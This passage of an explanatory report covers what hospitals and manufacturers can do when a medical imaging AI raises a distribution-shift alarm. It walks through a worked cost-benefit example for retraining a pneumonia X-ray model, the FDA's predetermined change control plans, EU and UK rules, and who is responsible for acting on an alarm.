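Perkonigg and colleagues' CASA carried out every step on medical images, from recognizing a new scanner to retraining the model. Its alarm is closer to a feature-based test than to the output-based test used in Toronto. All the scans came from stored collections, so no hospital acted on the results.

*ReclAIm* (2025) is a prototype that automates a similar loop. Staff type instructions in ordinary language to a group of AI agents, which monitor image classifiers and further train any whose performance falls. It monitors performance instead of the images, so it needs labels before it can raise an alarm.

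Retraining seems to have been rare among products on the market when *ReclAIm* appeared. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), an earlier analysis of updates to AI medical devices, found reports of retraining on new data for only six devices, although it found reports of unspecified algorithm improvements for 21.

Sometimes correcting the input is enough. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. Its monitoring system raised an alarm because the results of a blood test for the enzyme LDH had shifted. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the team then ran the model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction to the LDH values. This let them measure the shift's effect on the predictions without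 waiting for outcomes or changing the model. The account implies that the effect was small because LDH had little influence on the model's scores. An imaging department could do something similar by reversing a change in image processing, if it knows exactly what changed.

The review *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly treats retraining as one option after an investigation of what caused the shift, not as an automatic response.

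### When retraining is worth its cost

The decision to retrain can be written as an inequality. Retraining is worthwhile if

q × N × g × h > L + V + R

The left side is the expected harm avoided:

- q is the probability that the shift has really made the model worse.
- N is the number of patients with the disease whom the model will see before the next planned update.
- g is the share of them whom the retrained model would catch but the current model, with its threshold reset, would miss.
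- h is the cost of one missed case.

On the right side, L is the cost of labels and V is the cost of validation, including any approval the change requires. R is the expected harm from the new version, which is the chance that it has an undetected fault multiplied by the damage the fault would do.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year on a new machine, and 10% of the patients have pneumonia. It plans to update the model in two years anyway, so N is 4,000 patients with pneumonia. If the new machine has reduced the model's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, retraining would catch 4% more of these patients than resetting the threshold, with the same number of false flags. Each missed case costs £2,000 in extra treatment and harm. Retraining would avoid 160 missed cases, worth £320,000.

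The hospital puts the expected cost of retraining at £110,000, made up of £60,000 for 3,000 labels at £20 each, £30,000 for validation, and £20,000 for a 10% chance that the new version has a fault causing 100 extra missed cases. Retraining is therefore clearly worthwhile if the model really has become worse.

An alarm doesn't establish that. If one alarm in four reflects a harmful shift, the expected benefit is £80,000, which is less than the cost. With these numbers, the hospital should retrain without further checks only if q exceeds 34%.

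The hospital could instead label a random 1,400 X-rays first, for £28,000. About 140 of them would show pneumonia, enough to detect the fall in sensitivity almost nine times in ten, with a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. Here are the three policies after an alarm:

| Policy | Average net benefit per alarm |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 |
| Retrain immediately | −£30,000 |
| Label 1,400 X-rays, and retrain if sensitivity has fallen | about +£14,000 |

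The result depends on these assumptions. If half of all alarms reflected a harmful shift, retraining immediately would gain £50,000 on average, but checking first would still gain more, at about £61,000. If the hospital planned to replace the machine in six months, N would be only 1,000 and the benefit of retraining would fall to £80,000, so even a confirmed fall in sensitivity would not justify retraining. The hospital would then do better to reset the threshold or stop using the model on that machine.

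The hardest number to estimate is g, because it describes a model that doesn't exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast it from the performance of earlier versions, and their method beat existing ones on seven datasets. They assume only 10 to 20 past models and datasets are available, but few hospitals have that many.

They also prove that the best plan retrains at most T − √(α/d) times, a limit that helps when the shift is gradual. Here T is the number of months in the plan, α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a month wrong, and d is the most that one more month of training data could change the model's error rate.

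In the X-ray example, the model reads about 1,667 scans a month, so α is 110,000/(1,667 × 2,000), or 0.033. If each extra month of data changes the error rate by at most d = 0.005 percentage points, or one error a year, the square root is 25.7. That is more than the 24 months in the plan, so the hospital should not retrain. If d is ten times larger, the formula allows at most 15 updates but gives little indication of how many would be worthwhile, so it is more useful for ruling out retraining than for scheduling it.

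## Rules for retraining an approved medical device

In the pneumonia example, retraining was the hospital's decision. But most hospitals buy their imaging AI and have no access to the model's parameters, so only the manufacturer can retrain it. The manufacturer can't release every retrained model, because regulators authorise a particular version.

Most of these products are locked, so the model stays the same until the manufacturer releases an update. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) noted in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, that every AI tool with regulatory approval was static and that hospitals could not tune any of them locally.

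In the United States, a manufacturer has to send the FDA a new marketing submission before it releases a change that could significantly affect a product's safety or effectiveness. Retraining usually falls under this rule because it can change every score. Recalibration may too, because its effect can also be large. In Aberdeen, new thresholds cut the share of women Mia would have recalled from 48% to 13%. If the authorised product already includes an adjustable threshold, a hospital can probably change that setting without this counting as a modification to the product.

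Some academic hospitals build their own models and could retrain them without a manufacturer. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for these models instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts support the idea in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

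### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA can also authorise updates in advance. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the product. An update that follows the plan needs no further submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. They are optional, according to the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

The FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's 2025 version has the same three parts:

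- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether every hospital will get the same update.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

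The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and accepting images from new scanner makes, models or versions. A plan could therefore cover both a new mammography machine and a software upgrade like the one in Aberdeen.

The product must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and to extend it to new X-ray machines. The manufacturer can add a machine without a new submission if the software's performance on it is statistically equivalent to its performance on the old ones. If the manufacturer also trains the model to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission, even though the X-rays are the same.

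The plan's wording also matters. In another FDA example, a plan for skin lesion software allows new phones and tablets whose cameras meet minimum specifications, but not a heat-sensing camera. By the same reasoning, a plan that mentions only conventional CT scanners probably wouldn't cover the photon-counting scanners that crashed the Mayo Clinic's artery model.

The cause of an alarm therefore affects what the manufacturer may do about it. Suppose a plan for an adult chest X-ray product covers new X-ray machines and new versions of their software:

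| Cause of the alarm | Can the manufacturer retrain under the plan? |
|---|---|
| A new make of X-ray machine | Yes, if the new version passes the plan's tests |
| A software upgrade on an existing machine | Yes, on the same condition |
| Children's X-rays sent to the product | No, it needs a new submission |
| A new disease that the product was never meant to detect | No, it needs a new submission |
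| A fault in the image processing | Retraining is the wrong response |

A shift test can't distinguish all of these, so someone has to investigate before the manufacturer knows which rules apply. The reissued guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA generally treats a product that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, and can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

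### Writing a plan for a new scanner

The FDA guidance lists observed drift as a possible trigger for retraining, along with a fixed schedule and a certain amount of new data. But in each of its six worked examples, the manufacturer wants to improve the product or extend its use, and none of the examples starts with a shift alarm.

An alarm-triggered plan for the pneumonia model from the last section might look like the following example, in which all the numbers are invented. A new make of X-ray machine has lowered the model's sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

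The manufacturer first has to turn "observed drift" into a rule that staff can follow:

1. Every week, compare the latest scores from each X-ray machine with the reference set.
2. If the p-value is below 0.001, check the image headers, the processing settings and the mix of patients.
3. If the cause is a machine that the plan covers, have experts label 1,400 random X-rays from machines of that type.
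4. Retrain if sensitivity on those X-rays is significantly below 80%.

The strict p-value threshold is necessary because the manufacturer monitors many hospitals. With 200 machines and one test per machine per week, a 5% significance level would give about 520 false alarms a year, while a 0.1% level would give about ten. The fourth step limits retraining to shifts that have done harm, but the guidance doesn't require it, so a manufacturer could propose retraining after the shift alarm alone.

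The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test scans separate from training scans, and generally to collect the test scans from several sites that did not supply training data. One hospital's scans are therefore generally not enough to complete the update. If that hospital is the first to buy the new machine, the manufacturer may have to wait for others to install it.

The manufacturer also has to produce labels in the way the plan describes. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrained the model as planned but used a different method to establish the correct answers, so it needed a new submission. If the pneumonia plan specifies readings by two radiologists, the manufacturer can't switch to labels from radiology reports to save money.

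In acceptance tests, the FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original product and the version just before it. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small losses add up. If each update could be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70% without failing a test.

For the pneumonia model, the plan could set three conditions:

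| Scans | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| New machine | Sensitivity significantly above 75% |
| Old machines | Sensitivity no more than two points below the original version |
| All machines | Specificity no more than two points below the original version |

The second condition guards against catastrophic forgetting. The first needs far more labels than the audit that triggered the update. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the test needs about 440 patients with pneumonia to have a four-in-five chance of passing. At a prevalence of 10%, that means labelling about 4,400 random X-rays, at a cost of £88,000 if each label costs £20. We allowed only £30,000 for validation in the last section, so the expected cost of retraining rises from £110,000 to £168,000. That is still well below the £320,000 benefit when the model really has become worse, but retraining after every alarm now looks even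 less sensible.

If the new version fails, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the version. The manufacturer may test again if the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Without this limit, the manufacturer could keep retraining until a version passed by luck. With five attempts and a 5% chance of wrongly passing each time, the chance of releasing an inadequate version could be as high as 25%. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias if it reuses the same test scans.

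The plan should state whether the update goes to every hospital or only to some. Sending it only to hospitals with the new machine protects the others if retraining has made the model worse on their images, but the manufacturer must then maintain two versions. The FDA would consider a plan in which software releases updates automatically, though it suggests limiting what the software may change.

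The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version. A manufacturer could promise to go back if the share of flagged X-rays on any type of machine goes outside its control limits and nobody can explain why within a week. This is safe for the old machines, but on the new one it would restore a model that had already proved inadequate in the audit, so the plan needs another fallback there, such as switching the product off.

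A manufacturer that writes this plan after the alarm can't use it immediately, because adding a plan to an authorised product requires a marketing submission. Changing an existing plan generally does too. The manufacturer therefore has to anticipate which kinds of shift will occur.

### What hospitals can find out about a plan

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). A hospital can look for a change control plan in a product's public summary, but the summary may not explain when the manufacturer would retrain. The FDA recommends that the summary cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. Retraining triggers are not on that list, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. A hospital that wants to know whether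 a shift alarm would lead to retraining should ask the manufacturer before buying.

The acceptance tests compare new versions with the original product, so the evidence for that product matters too. Lunde found that only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials. A retrained model can match the authorised version in every test and still have uncertain value for patients.

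### Monitoring after release

A change control plan covers updates, but doesn't by itself create a general duty to look for distribution shift. In early 2024, Brady and colleagues knew of no specific requirement for manufacturers to monitor AI performance over time. In its guidance on these plans, the FDA says only that it anticipates manufacturers will monitor safety and effectiveness as they release updates.

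In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the questions covered performance measures, data sources, review by human experts, and monitoring protocols that trigger further steps. The last topic is closely related to what a hospital or manufacturer should do after an alarm.

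So far, the request has led to more consultation but no rule. The FDA had already published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their use, including monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that the agency still planned to finalise it. In August, the FDA (2026) again asked about monitoring in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

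In November 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, announced that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. It was still looking for hospitals to help develop a framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect safety and performance data after sale. Most AI imaging products also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that checks devices against the rules, and the manufacturer may need that body's approval for a significant change.

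The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI that needs a notified body. The manufacturer has to monitor the product's performance throughout its life, and the hospital has to monitor it according to the manufacturer's instructions and stop using it if it may pose a serious risk. A planned change that the manufacturer described in its first assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification", so it doesn't require a new assessment under the Act. The medical device rules apply separately, so a planned retraining could be exempt from reassessment under the AI Act and still need a notified body's approval.

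These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so it should apply to medical devices.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme that works with companies to test how to regulate new kinds of medical AI. Its first round included FAMOS, the monitoring service from the two-trust pilot. The Airlock gathers evidence for future rules, and taking part doesn't authorise a manufacturer to retrain its product. The MHRA also tells manufacturers which software failures to report. One of its examples, cited by Brady and colleagues, is software that fails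 to identify signs of a stroke on a brain scan. Such reporting depends on someone noticing the failure, whereas a shift test could raise an alarm before anyone does.

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, argues that the UK, the EU and the US moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026. He warns that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is also drafting common advice, and its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate sections on monitoring and real-world performance.

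### Who acts on an alarm

The hospital usually has the scans and the manufacturer has the model, so neither can handle an alarm alone:

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Check the scanner, its software and the mix of patients | Hospital |
| Label a sample of local scans | Hospital, possibly with the manufacturer's help |
| Change the decision threshold | Depends on the product and its authorisation |
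| Retrain the model and release a new version | Manufacturer |
| Stop using the product | Hospital |

Brady and colleagues suggest that hospitals record the normal characteristics of their scans when they accept a product, then watch for changes in equipment, protocols and patients. A relevant change could trigger a new evaluation of the model's performance on recent local cases, but they don't propose using it to trigger retraining.

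In their key statements, they also advise re-evaluating the performance of every AI model at least once a year, but in their take-home points they advise only a yearly review of whether such an evaluation is needed. The difference matters to a breast screening service, which could need most of a year's scans to measure sensitivity.

Before monitoring finds a problem, the hospital should decide whom to notify, what to do and how the product will operate during the investigation. It should also test any new version itself, because an update that helps other hospitals may not help there. Continuous monitoring would reveal problems sooner, but Brady and colleagues think most hospitals can't afford to build a system for it.

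Many hospitals have no such arrangements. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Most of those who developed or used AI could describe a model that had failed, but in nearly every case someone had found the failure by chance or through an improvised check. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

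Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, because several professions help to introduce AI but none clearly has the job of maintaining it. Owens and colleagues blame incentives. Hospitals fear being left behind if they adopt AI slowly, and they may avoid liability for harms they never looked for. The liability explanation is hard to test with interviews, because people rarely admit to avoiding information for legal reasons. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the vacuum, since nearly all the interviewees knew that performance could decline.

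The study can't show how common the vacuum is, because Owens and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other participants, and the interviews covered healthcare AI in general. The Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Unilabs have organised monitoring programmes, but the interviews suggest that an alarm could easily reach a hospital where nobody has the authority or time to investigate it.

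One interviewee described a team that tries retraining its models when their predictions move outside set limits. A hospital that buys its AI can't retrain it, but it can plan its response in advance. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. The contract could also require the manufacturer to give notice of updates, explain its retraining triggers and respond to an alarm within a fixed time. The hospital can switch the product off while it waits for labels or a new version, because doing so doesn't change the authorised model.
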